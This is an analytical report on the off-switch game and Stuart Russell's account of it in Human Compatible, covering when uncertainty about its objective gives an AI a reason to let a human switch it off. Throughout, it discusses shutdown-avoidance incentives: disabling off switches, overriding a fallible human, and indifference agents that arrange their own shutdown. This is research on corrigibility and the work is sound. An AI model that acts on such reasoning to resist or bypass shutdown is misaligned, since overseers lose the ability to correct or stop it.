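# The off-switch game in popular accounts: does uncertainty about its objective make an AI accept shutdown?

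## Why a machine might resist being switched off, and Russell's proposal

The off-switch game is a mathematical model of one robot and one human, in which the human can switch the robot off and the robot can stop her from doing so. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues used it in *The Off-Switch Game* (preprint 2016, conference paper 2017) to study when an artificial agent has a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the game's single round, the robot has a plan and can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or *defer*, which means proposing the plan and abiding by the human's decision to allow it or to switch the robot off. The paper's main theorem gives conditions under which a robot that is unsure whether its plan is good for the human does best to defer.

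Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was one of the paper's four authors. Russell (2019) brought the idea to general readers in *Human Compatible*, and talks and explainers by other people followed. The worry behind it is much older. In a 1951 radio lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing imagined machines that think better than people do, and suggested that people might keep them subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Russell admits that he thought of the same remedy early on, as most people do when they hear about the problem, but he thinks it fails.

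### The coffee argument

Russell argues that a machine might resist being switched off because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose a machine's only objective is to fetch coffee, and it is capable enough to foresee the effects of its actions. If someone switches it off on the way to the kitchen, it will fail. Disabling the switch makes success more likely, so a machine that picks whatever makes success most likely will disable it. The same applies to a machine that is curing cancer or calculating the digits of pi. Staying on is an *instrumental* goal, meaning that it helps the machine reach some other goal. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives the example of a chess robot, which should try to stay on because it can't play chess while it is off.

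Russell argues that a machine can have a reason to avoid being switched off even if nobody builds in a drive to preserve itself. Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, had argued that machines would have no such drive unless engineers built one in. In a debate with LeCun, quoted in the post *Fetch The Coffee!*, Russell gave a toy example. An agent gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise. A human nearby will switch it off with probability *p* before it gets there, so its average reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves her alone. If the agent has a button that disables the human, pressing it raises the reward to 1. Since 1 is more than 1 − *p* for any *p* above zero, the best plan includes pressing the button.

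For the toy problem this is plain arithmetic, as Russell said, though it assumes that pressing the button doesn't reduce the reward. If pressing it reduced the reward by a tenth, the agent would press only when *p* was above one tenth. A designer could also write the human's safety into the objective, which would change the result. Russell answers that designers will always leave something out. A self-driving car told to reach the airport as fast as possible does 180 miles an hour. If the speed limit is added, it swerves through traffic to hold the maximum. Engineers can go on patching a car until it drives roughly as a human would. With a far more capable machine, they might not get the chance, and its objective would be wrong in just the cases where they most needed the switch.

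Philosophers have questioned a different step in the argument. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) grants that survival would help with a wide range of goals but denies that this makes agents with those goals likely to pursue it. An agent may have several goals, and without knowing what they are and how much weight it gives each, nobody can tell whether it would favour staying on. On the other side, Turner and colleagues showed that agents which maximise their average reward tend to avoid shutdown, because shutdown is a state that leads only to itself and so closes off every other option. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines this work and criticises the next step, from avoiding shutdown to taking power from humanity, for which Turner and colleagues offered no extended argument. The off-switch game needs only the weaker claim that a fixed goal gives a machine *some*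 reason to stay on, which neither criticism refutes.

An AI might also resist shutdown for a reason the coffee argument doesn't cover. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose human ultimately wants it to shut down. If the agent confuses the value of getting closer to a goal with the reward for reaching it, it collects a little false reward for every step towards shutdown, and may stay on indefinitely to keep collecting. This agent treats survival as an end in itself, whereas Russell's argument and his proposed remedy concern survival as a means.

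### Utility, priors and evidence

Russell's proposal uses a few terms from decision theory, which I illustrate here with an example from *Human Compatible* and invented numbers. Robbie, a robot, must book a plane seat for Harriet but does not know whether she prefers the aisle or the window. *Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is for her, such as 10 for the seat she prefers and 0 for the other. Robbie's *prior* is the set of probabilities he gives to her possible preferences before observing her, such as 60 per cent for the aisle and 40 per cent for the window. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by its probability. Booking the aisle has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 and booking the window has 4, so Robbie books the aisle.

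Suppose Robbie first sees Harriet accept a window seat on another flight without looking at the seat map. He estimates that someone who prefers the aisle would do this one time in five, and someone who prefers the window four times in five. *Updating* means multiplying the prior probability of each preference by the probability of what he saw given that preference, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. This gives 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for the aisle and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for the window, so the probability that Harriet prefers the aisle is now 0.12 / 0.44, or about 27 per cent. The window seat now has an expected utility of about 7.3 and the aisle about 2.7, so Robbie changes the booking.

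If the robot had no chance of seeing Harriet do anything, his uncertainty would make no difference to his behaviour. He would act like a robot with a fixed objective that scored the aisle at 6 and the window at 4. Russell explains in a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, that uncertainty averages out when nothing can resolve it and matters only when more evidence may come, a condition that is easily left out in retellings.

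### An earlier attempt: indifference

Before the Berkeley group turned to uncertainty, others had tried to repair the fixed objective itself. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) supplied the usual terms for the problem. It calls an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. Such an agent does not deceive or manipulate its makers, repairs a broken shutdown button or at least reports it, and makes any new agents it builds corrigible too.

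In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have two utility functions, which are rules for scoring outcomes. U<sub>N</sub> covers normal work and may contain mistakes, and U<sub>S</sub> rewards shutting down. The obvious design scores the agent by U<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button and by U<sub>S</sub> if somebody does. Soares and colleagues proved that under this design, if shutting down scores too low, the agent will give up some utility to keep the programmers from pressing the button. If it scores too high, the agent will give up some utility to make them press it, for instance by doing something alarming.

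So they examined a way of balancing the two cases, building on an idea of their co-author Stuart Armstrong. To the score for shutting down they added a correction that depends on the agent's first action, a₁:

f(a₁) = E[U<sub>N</sub> | not pressed; a₁] − E[U<sub>S</sub> | pressed; a₁]

Here E is the expected value. When someone presses the button, the correction adds the utility the agent would have expected had nobody pressed it, and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The agent's expected utility is then the same whether or not someone presses the button, so it will not give up any utility just to make a press more or less likely.

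An agent that is indifferent to whether its shutdown button is pressed has no incentive to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues imagine such an agent writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines obey a shutdown command took any extra effort, the agent wouldn't do it. The agent may also arrange for its own button to be pressed. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to it on heads and nothing on tails, so watching the coin has an expected utility of 5. The agent calculates as though the button won't be pressed. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, its calculation includes only heads and the expected utility becomes 10, so it builds the arm. Soares and colleagues conclude that the problem is wide open.

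Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the robot is, at best, indifferent. *The Off Switch*, a set of slides for a talk by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, shows why a fixed objective has trouble doing any better. Suppose the robot's plan is worth *U* under its objective, being off is worth zero, and the robot treats the human switching it off as a chance event with probability *q*. Leaving the decision to her is then worth (1 − *q*) × *U*, which lies between zero and *U*. If *U* is positive, the robot does better by bypassing her. If *U* is negative, it does better by switching itself off, which makes it useless. Deferring can tie with the better of these options but never beat it. The 2017 paper aimed to find a robot for which deferring is strictly better.

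### Russell's three principles

In the calculation on those slides, a human reaching for the switch is like lightning striking the robot, something that happens with a certain probability and tells it nothing. Russell's proposal is to make her decision informative. He states it in *Human Compatible* as three principles, meant as guidance for the people who design AI systems and not as laws for the machines to obey:

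1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is what humans do.

"Preferences" covers everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future. The machine puts no value on its own existence, but it may still protect itself because it has more useful work to do or because its owner would have to pay for repairs.

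With that last allowance, the coffee argument applies again, since a machine can't satisfy anyone's preferences while it is off. Even with an unselfish objective, a machine that was certain it knew what people wanted, and did not trust them to act on it, would have that reason to resist being switched off. Weakening the reason takes all three principles, because the machine must also think that its plan may be a bad one and that the human's attempt to switch it off is a sign of this. Being off may then be the outcome that serves her best, and the machine finds out from her decision.

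The formal version is an *assistance game*, in which a human and a robot are both scored by the human's preferences. The human knows those preferences, while the robot starts with a prior over them and updates it as it watches her act. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced these games under the name in its title and also used coffee as an example. A robot that watches someone in the morning should learn that the person wants coffee, without coming to want any itself. Because both players gain when the robot understands the human's preferences, the human has a reason to teach as well as to act. The off-switch game is a very small assistance game in which the human can only allow the robot's plan or stop it.

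In 2015, Soares and colleagues had already doubted that uncertainty about utility would be enough to make a system accept shutdown. They imagined programmers who tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect that they can simply complain if it does something alarming. Unsure what satisfies people, the system would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people. Uncertainty makes the system willing to learn only about the question its designers gave it, which is the wrong one. Russell's principles replace it with the much broader question of what people prefer, all things considered. Whether that is broad enough depends on how the designers tell the machine to interpret human behaviour, which a theorem about a one-round game takes as given.

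The popular claim, often all that reached the public, is that a machine that is uncertain about its objective will let itself be switched off. It doesn't mention evidence, whether the human chooses well, or what the machine believed to begin with. This report therefore has to establish what "The Off-Switch Game" proved, what Russell and those who came after him told the public, and whether the difference would matter to someone trying to switch off a real machine.

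## What the off-switch theorem says and how it is proved

The 2017 theorem compares the three options open to a robot that has a plan and faces a human who knows whether she wants the plan carried out. The proof is a few lines long and shows that only one kind of uncertainty gives the robot a reason to defer to her.

### The moves and the payoffs

The robot has a single action in mind. Its utility for the human is a number, *U*, which she knows and the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the robot move first and choose between acting at once, switching itself off and deferring to her. Acting at once bypasses her, and disabling the off switch is one way of doing it. The robot's goal is to maximise the human's utility, so one table of payoffs serves for both players:

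| Robot's move | Human chooses "off" | Human chooses "go ahead" |
|---|---|---|
| Defer | 0 | *U* |
| Act | *U* | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Her choice affects the outcome only in the top row. In the other rows, the robot has already acted or switched itself off before she can intervene. By convention, "off" has a value of zero, so *U* is positive if she is better off with the action than with the robot off, and negative if she is worse off.

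Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human can't simply write down her utility function and hand it over, which is also the position of people who give objectives to complex AI systems. The robot therefore starts with a prior over *U*. Let π(*U*) be the probability that she allows the action when its utility is *U*. Deferring then has an expected utility of E[π(*U*) × *U*], where E is the average over the robot's prior. Acting is worth E[*U*] and switching off is worth 0. The incentive to defer is the difference between deferring and the better of these two:

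Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max{E[*U*], 0}

This is Equation 1 of the paper. The sentence introducing it describes Δ as the difference between acting and the next best option, which seems to be a slip, since the formula starts from the value of deferring. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) defines Δ in words that match the formula. A robot that maximises expected utility will defer if Δ is positive and won't if Δ is negative. If Δ is zero, the model doesn't determine what the robot will do.

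### The proof

A rational human, in this game, allows the action exactly when *U* is zero or more. Theorem 1 makes two statements about a robot that faces such a human:

- Δ is never negative, whatever the robot's prior.
- If the prior gives some probability to positive values of *U* and some to negative values, then Δ is above zero and deferring is the robot's only best move.

Russell proves the main part in a note to *Human Compatible*, using Robbie and Harriet again. Let P(*u*) be Robbie's prior probability density over the utility of his plan. The value of acting is the average of *u* over the whole range, and Russell splits the integral at zero:

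EU(act) = ∫<sub>−∞</sub><sup>0</sup> P(*u*) · *u* d*u* + ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> P(*u*) · *u* d*u*

If Robbie defers, Harriet lets him go ahead when *u* is positive and switches him off when it is negative. In the negative region he therefore gets 0 instead of *u*:

EU(defer) = ∫<sub>−∞</sub><sup>0</sup> P(*u*) · 0 d*u* + ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> P(*u*) · *u* d*u*

The right-hand integrals are identical. The left-hand integral is zero for deferring and zero or less for acting, so deferring is worth at least as much as acting. The two are equal only when the negative values have zero probability, meaning Robbie is already certain that Harriet would not object.

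Russell's note ends after comparing deferring with acting, but the theorem also requires a comparison with switching off. The value of deferring is an average of numbers that are never below zero, so it can't be less than the zero Robbie gets by switching himself off. It equals zero only when there is no chance that the action has positive value.

The result is easier to use with two abbreviations. Let *G* be the right-hand integral, which is the gain Robbie expects from the cases where Harriet would like his plan. Let *L* be the size of the left-hand integral for acting, which is the loss he expects from the cases where she wouldn't. Both already include the probabilities of those cases. Acting is worth *G* − *L*, switching off is worth 0 and deferring is worth *G*. Deferring therefore beats acting by *L* and beats switching off by *G*, and the incentive is whichever is smaller:

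Δ = min(*G*, *L*)

Even a tiny probability of harm makes *L* positive. If Robbie thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the plan is worth −5 or worse, *L* is at least 0.005. The 2017 proof uses the same reasoning to show that Δ is positive.

Most details of the prior don't affect the robot's best move. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) extended the game to any prior and any pattern of human error, and found that the best move depends on five numbers. Two describe how reliable the human is. If the human is rational, only the other three matter: the probability that *U* is not negative, the average of *U* when it is not negative, and the average when it is negative.

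### Booking a hotel

In Russell's worked example in *Human Compatible*, Robbie is Harriet's personal assistant and is deciding whether to book her into an expensive hotel. Robbie thinks its net value to her, after the price, could be anything from −40 to +60, with every value equally likely. The average is +10, so if he could only book or drop out of the job, he would book and accept a 40 per cent chance of making her unhappy.

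If he explains the plan and waits, there is a 60 per cent chance that she will let him go ahead. In those cases the value lies between 0 and 60 and averages 30. In the other 40 per cent she stops him and the value is 0. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18, so Δ is 18 − 10 = 8. The formula also gives 8, since *G* is 18 and the values she would reject average −20, which makes *L* 0.4 × 20 = 8.

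Russell also mentions a range from −60 to +40, which has an average of −10. If Robbie couldn't consult Harriet, he would switch himself off and book nothing, which is worth 0. If he can defer, there is a 40 per cent chance that she will want the hotel, at an average value of 20, so deferring is worth 8. The incentive to defer is again 8, this time compared with switching himself off. The theorem thus covers a robot that might otherwise drop a good plan as well as one that might go ahead with a bad one, and in both cases its best choice is to put the plan to Harriet.

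Neth works through a version in which Robbie is much more confident. The range is −10 to +90, so he is 90 per cent sure that Harriet would want the hotel. Booking at once is worth 40 and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 0 = 40.5, so Δ is only 0.5.

| Robbie's prior for the hotel | Act | Switch off | Defer | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to +60 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 8 |
| −60 to +40 | −10 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
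| −10 to +90 | 40 | 0 | 40.5 | 0.5 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that the argument works even if the robot is highly confident that its plan is good. Δ does stay positive, but moving the range up by 30 has cut it to a sixteenth of its former size. They plot the same pattern for bell-shaped (Gaussian) priors. If the mean of the prior is 10, Δ is about 4 when the standard deviation is 20, about 0.8 when it is 10, and about 0.04 when it is 5. In the last case, Robbie still prefers to defer, but almost any other consideration would outweigh that preference.

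### When asking has a price

The most obvious such consideration is that questions take up Harriet's time. The payoff table leaves this out, since the action is worth *U* whether or not the robot asks first. In the book, Russell instead supposes that Robbie knows at least that Harriet's time is valuable. If asking reduces the payoff by *c*, deferring is worth *G* − *c* and is the best move only while *c* is less than Δ. With the −40 to +60 prior, Robbie asks as long as the reduction is less than 8. With the −10 to +90 prior, a reduction of 0.6 is enough to make him book the hotel without asking.

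Later models of robots that can consult a person contain the same threshold. *CATWAY* (2026) proves that a robot that may query an ambiguous instruction should ask exactly when the answer is expected to prevent more loss than asking causes. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, imagines a warehouse robot whose sensors show that its next move will probably topple a stack of goods. Asking the operator causes a loss of 100, and the move would cause her a loss of 840 if she has one of the two sets of preferences the robot considers possible. If she understands what the question signals, asking is worthwhile only when the robot gives those preferences a probability above 100/840, or about 12 per cent.

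Russell thinks this is as it should be. If Harriet is grumpy about interruptions, she shouldn't be surprised when Robbie sometimes does things she doesn't like. That seems right for hotel bookings, but it is less comfortable if "acting" means disabling an off switch. The game uses one move for both acting without asking and disabling the switch, but in practice a robot could do the first without the second. This would take none of Harriet's time unless she wanted to use the switch, though she would have to notice for herself that something was wrong, whereas in the game the robot tells her its plan. Interruptions are therefore a stronger objection to a robot that seeks approval for everything than to one that merely leaves its switch working.

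A designer could also penalise Robbie for bypassing Harriet. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a penalty for disabling the switch as a possible extension but don't analyse it. With a penalty of *d*, deferring would beat acting by *L* + *d* − *c*, so a large enough *d* would make Robbie defer even if he had no doubts about the hotel. He would then be deferring because of the penalty rather than uncertainty.

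### Uncertainty about the sign

Suppose Robbie knows that Harriet will like the hotel but not how much. It is worth either +10 or +60 to her, and he thinks the two equally likely. He is uncertain about his objective, since he doesn't know how much his plan would contribute to it. Booking at once is worth 35 on average. Deferring is also worth 35, because Harriet will say yes in either case, so *L* and Δ are both zero. If asking reduces the payoff even slightly, he will book without consulting her.

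Robbie has a reason to defer only if he is unsure of the *sign* of the utility, that is, whether Harriet would be better off if he did nothing. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), summarising the original result in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, say that the action must have some probability of being good and some probability of being bad. Russell's general statement in *Human Compatible* similarly applies only if Robbie is not completely certain that he is about to do what Harriet herself would do. The popular claim omits any such condition, and the robot that can't tell +10 from +60 is a counterexample to it, even when the human is perfectly rational and asking has no downside.

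More uncertainty means a larger incentive for the bell-shaped priors that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted, but not in general. Δ is 0.25 if every value between −1 and +1 is equally likely, but zero if every value between +10 and +60 is equally likely, even though the second range is 25 times as wide.

A robot can have a strong reason to ask the human a question even when it has no reason to leave her the off switch. Suppose there are two hotels, one worth 60 to Harriet and the other worth 10, and Robbie can't tell which is which. Asking her which she prefers would raise the expected utility from 35 to 60. But in the off-switch game she can only allow his plan or stop it, and she would allow either hotel because both are better than no booking. He would learn nothing from her decision, so his uncertainty gives him no reason to wait for it.

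As long as Robbie is right that both values are positive, none of this harms Harriet, who would never want to stop him. But the same reasoning applies to machines that people worry about, such as one working on a cure for cancer. It might have many doubts about how people weigh cost, speed and side effects, and still be sure that they would rather have it running than switched off. Under the theorem, it would then have no positive incentive to let them switch it off.

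### A robot that is certain

If the robot knows *U* exactly, there is nothing to average over, and Equation 1 becomes

Δ = π(*U*) × *U* − max{*U*, 0}

When *U* is positive, the best alternative to deferring is to act, and Δ = −(1 − π(*U*)) × *U*. When *U* is negative, the best alternative is to switch off, and Δ = π(*U*) × *U*. Δ is never positive. It is zero in the first case only if the human is sure to allow the action, and in the second only if she is sure to stop it.

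So a robot that is certain of an action's value to the human is indifferent between deferring and deciding for itself if she is rational, and does better to override her if she might make a mistake. Suppose Robbie knows that the hotel is worth +10 to Harriet, but one time in five she misreads the price and turns down a hotel worth booking. Deferring is worth 8 and booking is worth 10, so Δ is −2 and he books. If he knows that the hotel is worth −10 and that she would wrongly approve it one time in five, deferring is worth −2 and dropping the plan is worth 0, so he does better to drop it without consulting her.

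This is the paper's Corollary 1, which says that deferring is optimal for a robot with no uncertainty if and only if the human is rational. Equation 4, the accompanying formula, appears to have its two cases swapped. It gives −*U* × (1 − π(*U*)) for negative *U* and π(*U*) × *U* otherwise. If *U* is 10 and π(*U*) is 0.8, Δ comes out as +8 when it should be −2. As printed, the formula could never give a negative number, and the corollary would be false. The corollary does follow from Equation 1, except in the trivial case where *U* is exactly zero and the human's choice makes no difference.

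The wording around the corollary has also varied. In the preprint, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduce it as a condition for Δ to be above zero, which can't happen when the robot is certain. They changed this to "zero or above" in the conference version. Wängberg and colleagues summarise the result by saying that Δ is positive if the human is rational, and they count a Δ of zero as an incentive to defer. But a robot with a Δ of zero has no more reason to defer than not to, like the indifferent agent Soares and colleagues had already described.

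When the human makes mistakes, a robot that can't tell +10 from +60 has no more reason to defer than one that is certain. If Harriet wrongly refuses one time in five, whichever value is true, deferring is worth 28 and booking is worth 35. Δ is −7, so Robbie overrides her even though he is uncertain about his objective. If he is also unsure whether the value is positive or negative, that uncertainty favours deferring and must be weighed against her mistakes. The paper's second theorem gives this balance for bell-shaped priors.

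### The premises

When the proof replaces the negative values with zeros, it assumes that Harriet knows what the plan is worth to her and chooses accordingly. It also assumes that Robbie is sure she will, because he is the one calculating the expected utilities. He calculates them from his own prior, and the theorem holds for any prior, accurate or not. It therefore shows what Robbie has reason to do given what he believes, but doesn't guarantee that Harriet will be happy with the result.

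The game's setup also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the objective, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name as an important limitation. With another source, a robot might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself. In the first hotel example, suppose Robbie could find out for free, without asking Harriet, whether the hotel's value to her was positive. He could then book it only when it was. That would be worth 18, the same as deferring, so Δ would fall from 8 to zero.

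The game also ends after one decision. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) point out that a robot that is off can't keep observing, learning or acting, and that the original game avoids this loss because it has no later rounds. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether a result about one robot carries over to several. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues deliberately kept the game simple. They describe it as an abstract model that, like the Prisoner's Dilemma, stands in for many more complicated situations, and they expect its central idea to carry over to those.

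For a strictly positive incentive to defer, the theorem needs all of the following:

1. The robot's only aim is to maximise the human's utility.
2. She knows that utility and chooses by it, and the robot is sure that she does.
3. The robot gives some probability to the action being good for her and some to its being bad.
4. Asking her is free.
5. Her choice is the robot's only source of information about her utility.
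6. There is one round, with one human and one robot.

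## How Human Compatible presents the result

In *Human Compatible*, Russell spends about four pages on the off-switch game, in the eighth of ten chapters. He also states its conclusion in chapters 1, 7 and 10, with few or no conditions. Most of the conditions appear in chapters 8 and 9, where he acknowledges that the result assumes a rational human and that a machine could start with a bad prior or too narrow a hypothesis space. He is confident that the idealised result will hold for real machines, but he offers no proof that it will.

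### The conclusion comes first

The book first states a version of the result on page 12, at the end of the opening chapter. Russell proposes building machines that pursue people's objectives and grants that they will be unsure what those objectives are. He writes that this uncertainty "implies that machines will necessarily defer to humans", and that they will ask permission, accept correction and let people switch them off. This adds "necessarily" to the popular claim. The context supplies one of the premises the result needs, that the machines are built to serve people, but not the others. The robot that can't tell whether a hotel is worth +10 or +60 to Harriet shows that uncertainty alone doesn't imply deference.

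Russell gives the argument in chapter 7, where he introduces the three principles. He expects the approach to eventually produce machines that pose no danger to people, however clever the machines become. On page 175 he writes that a machine uncertain about the true objective will show "a kind of humility", and will, for example, defer to humans and let them switch it off. He attaches no further condition to this claim. On the next page he concludes that the machine has "a positive incentive to allow itself to be switched off".

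Russell's reasoning in *Human Compatible* includes two of the theorem's premises. The first is that the plan may be bad for the human, which the machine recognizes because it isn't sure what counts as wrong. The second is that she will switch it off "only if it's doing something wrong", which is half of what makes a human rational in the game. This half is the one that matters when the machine's alternative is to act, because if she never stops a good plan, deferring can't be worse than acting, even if she lets some bad plans through. Russell presents both premises as conclusions the machine reaches itself. He doesn't tell readers at this point that they are assumptions, or what the machine would do if it thought she might switch it off by mistake.

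Russell gives some warnings nearby. On page 174 he calls the idea that people have stable preferences an idealisation, which he will accept for the time being. On page 177 he says that people are not perfectly rational, and that a machine must allow for this when it treats their choices as evidence of their preferences. But he is discussing how machines learn about preferences in general, and he leaves readers to work out that the same imperfection affects the off-switch argument two pages earlier.

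### Rigid beams and rational humans

Chapter 8 is called "Provably Beneficial AI", and Russell writes on its first page that the phrase is "an aspiration rather than a promise". He adds that a theorem is only as good as its assumptions. Mathematicians can make their assumptions true by definition, but a proof applies to real AI systems only if its assumptions are true of the world.

Engineers often work with imaginary worlds, and Russell's example on page 186 is the rigid beam. A structural engineer may start by assuming that a beam doesn't bend at all. No such beam exists, but if the forces would bend a real steel beam by only a tiny amount, the engineer can be reasonably confident in the answer. If huge forces are pushing on the beam from both ends, the same assumption can be disastrous, because a slight bend increases the sideways forces, which bend the beam further until it fails. A good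 engineer recognises this case and redoes the analysis with a flexible beam of stiffness *K*.

On page 189, Russell says the chapter's theorems will typically assume a rational human, which is "a bit like assuming a rigid beam". He adds in parentheses that it is "probably much worse", because humans are not even close to being rational. The theorems' insights still hold with "a certain degree of randomness" in what people do, but he thinks it far from clear what happens with the complexities of real humans. He also warns that when a proof of safety succeeds, researchers need to check that it hasn't done so because of unrealistically strong assumptions.

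This is candid, but it omits that the rigid beam is useful to engineers because they can estimate how far a real beam will bend and how much the bending matters. Russell gives no comparable estimate for human error. He does say, on page 200, that the more randomly Harriet behaves, the more uncertain Robbie has to be before he defers to her. He also admits that AI researchers, unlike structural engineers, have very little experience with the assumptions their theorems will need.

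For the one-round game, a simple estimate is easy to work out. Suppose Harriet gives the wrong answer with the same probability *e* whatever the plan is worth, and Robbie knows this. Let *G* again be the gain he expects from the cases where she would like the plan, and *L* the loss he expects from the cases where she wouldn't. Deferring is now worth (1 − *e*) × *G* − *e* × *L*, and it is still his best move as long as

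*e* < min(*G*, *L*) / (*G* + *L*)

For the hotel worth between −40 and +60, the limit is about 31 per cent, so even a careless Harriet is worth consulting. For the hotel worth between −10 and +90, it is about 1.2 per cent. Robbie is 90 per cent sure that Harriet would want this hotel. If she makes the wrong choice more than about once in 80 decisions, he does better to book it without asking. The rational-human assumption therefore does little harm when the robot has serious doubts. But when the robot is nearly certain, a very small departure from rationality reverses the answer, and that is also when people would most need the switch if the robot were wrong.

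The second theorem by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drops the assumption that the human is rational. Its formula for the robot's incentive to defer includes the average rate at which she becomes more likely to allow a plan as its value to her rises. The theorem covers many patterns of human error, but only for a robot with a bell-shaped prior. In the book, Russell mentions that the model can include human error but doesn't describe this theorem.

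Buckling may have a counterpart too, though Russell doesn't draw the comparison. A robot that misreads Harriet's mistakes as preferences could become more confident in its wrong beliefs about what she wants and consult her less, which would give her fewer chances to correct it. The one-round game can't show this because it ends with her first decision.

Other false assumptions leave out the route by which things go wrong, so knowing how much error a theorem tolerates wouldn't help. Russell gives the example of a password system that is provably secure as a digital process, but an attacker can defeat it by listening to the keyboard or measuring voltages on the power line. Likewise, designers might prove that a learning program can't overwrite its own code, but the program might still persuade people to change the code for it.

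On page 187 Russell sketches the kind of theorem he would eventually like to have. It would apply to a machine with certain components, connected in a certain way to each other and to their environment, with certain learning algorithms and "a few more conditions". It would establish that the machine's behaviour will, with very high probability, be very close in value for humans to the best that any machine with the same resources could achieve. He wants this to hold however smart the components become, and says researchers are a long way from proving it for really intelligent machines in the real world. Nearly everything he specifies is about the machine and its surroundings. Assumptions about how people choose would have to be among the "few more conditions", and the off-switch result depends heavily on those assumptions.

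He also considers some assumptions indispensable, because "otherwise we might as well go home". These include the assumptions that the universe follows fairly constant laws and that people have roughly coherent and stable preferences about what happens. Rational choice isn't among his examples. He seems to regard it as a temporary assumption that researchers can later remove, which helps explain why he can call it so unrealistic and still be optimistic about the result.

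### The conditions around the game

When Russell reaches the game, on page 197, he calls a machine's uncertainty about its objective "essential" if people are to be sure that they can turn it off. He is now claiming that uncertainty is necessary, whereas on page 12 he claimed that it was enough to make machines defer. The theorem doesn't show that uncertainty is necessary either, since a large enough penalty for bypassing Harriet would also make Robbie defer.

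Russell argues against such alternatives a few pages later. The logician Moshe Vardi had suggested giving the robot the goal of fetching the coffee while not disabling its off switch. Russell replies that the robot could obey to the letter and still surround the switch with a moat full of piranhas. He argues more generally that if a sufficiently intelligent machine has an incentive to bring something about, people won't be able to write a prohibition without loopholes. He compares this to tax law, which people have tried and failed to make watertight for thousands of years. His use of the word "essential" therefore depends on both the mathematics and this plausible but informal argument about loopholes.

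Russell states the premise that Harriet knows what she wants in a parenthesis on page 197: "or so we assume, in this simple case". After the hotel example, he gives the general result that Robbie will prefer to let Harriet decide as long as Robbie "is not completely certain that he's about to do what Harriet ...". This is much more careful than the popular claim. A robot that can't tell +10 from +60 is certain that Harriet would go ahead, so the result doesn't apply to it. Russell also states the converse, that Robbie has no incentive to let Harriet decide if he is certain what she will decide.

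The general result is false as worded unless Harriet chooses rightly, which the book assumes in a parenthesis two pages earlier. If she wrongly turns down one good hotel in five, a Robbie who knows that the hotel is good can't be certain what she would do, but he does better to book it without asking.

After allowing for the inconvenience of interrupting Harriet, Russell soon turns to her mistakes. He says that Robbie will be less inclined to defer to her if she sometimes acts against her own interests, and that this is as it should be. His example is a self-driving car, which shouldn't let a naughty two-year-old switch it off in the middle of the freeway. The example makes the exception look safer than it is, because a two-year-old is obviously a poor judge of driving. Russell doesn't consider the worrying case at this point, in which a machine wrongly treats a competent adult as an equally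 poor judge.

Russell's account of the game omits the premise that Harriet's decision is Robbie's only source of information about what she wants. In chapter 7, he even gives the abundance of other sources as a reason for optimism. Machines can learn what people like from books, films and broadcasts, and from how they arrange their houses, such as putting vases in the middle of the table so that they don't fall off. This information should make a machine more useful, but it can also weaken the machine's reason to wait for Harriet's decision.

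Russell also considers what happens as Robbie learns more and more about Harriet. He says on pages 200 to 202 that Robbie will eventually stop deferring to her. He considers this harmless if Robbie's prior gave some probability to her true preferences. If the prior ruled them out, Robbie may become certain of something false and end up resembling "the bad old AI systems with fixed objectives", with no inclination to let her turn him off. Russell's remedy is to rule nothing out in advance, which he admits is hard in practice. He knows of no working robot that can extend its list of hypotheses in the way this would require.

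### What is supposed to survive

Just before he raises that problem, Russell writes that he is "confident" that the core idea will survive elaborations of the model. He defines this idea as the connection between a machine's uncertainty about human preferences and helpful, deferential behaviour. In an endnote, he suggests that the next elaboration might be a Harriet who does not yet know her own preferences about some aspect of the world, or has not yet formed them. This would relax one of the theorem's central premises, that she knows what the plan is worth to her.

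The claim that a connection between uncertainty and deference will survive is fairly weak, because it can be true even when a machine has good reason to disable its switch. For instance, Robbie's doubts about a plan may give it a reason to defer, but Harriet's mistakes may give it a stronger reason not to. Garber and colleagues later examined another version of the game, in which the human and the AI each see only part of the situation, and found that this gives the AI new incentives to disable its off switch. Neither result breaks the connection, but in both cases the AI may still prevent the human from switching it off.

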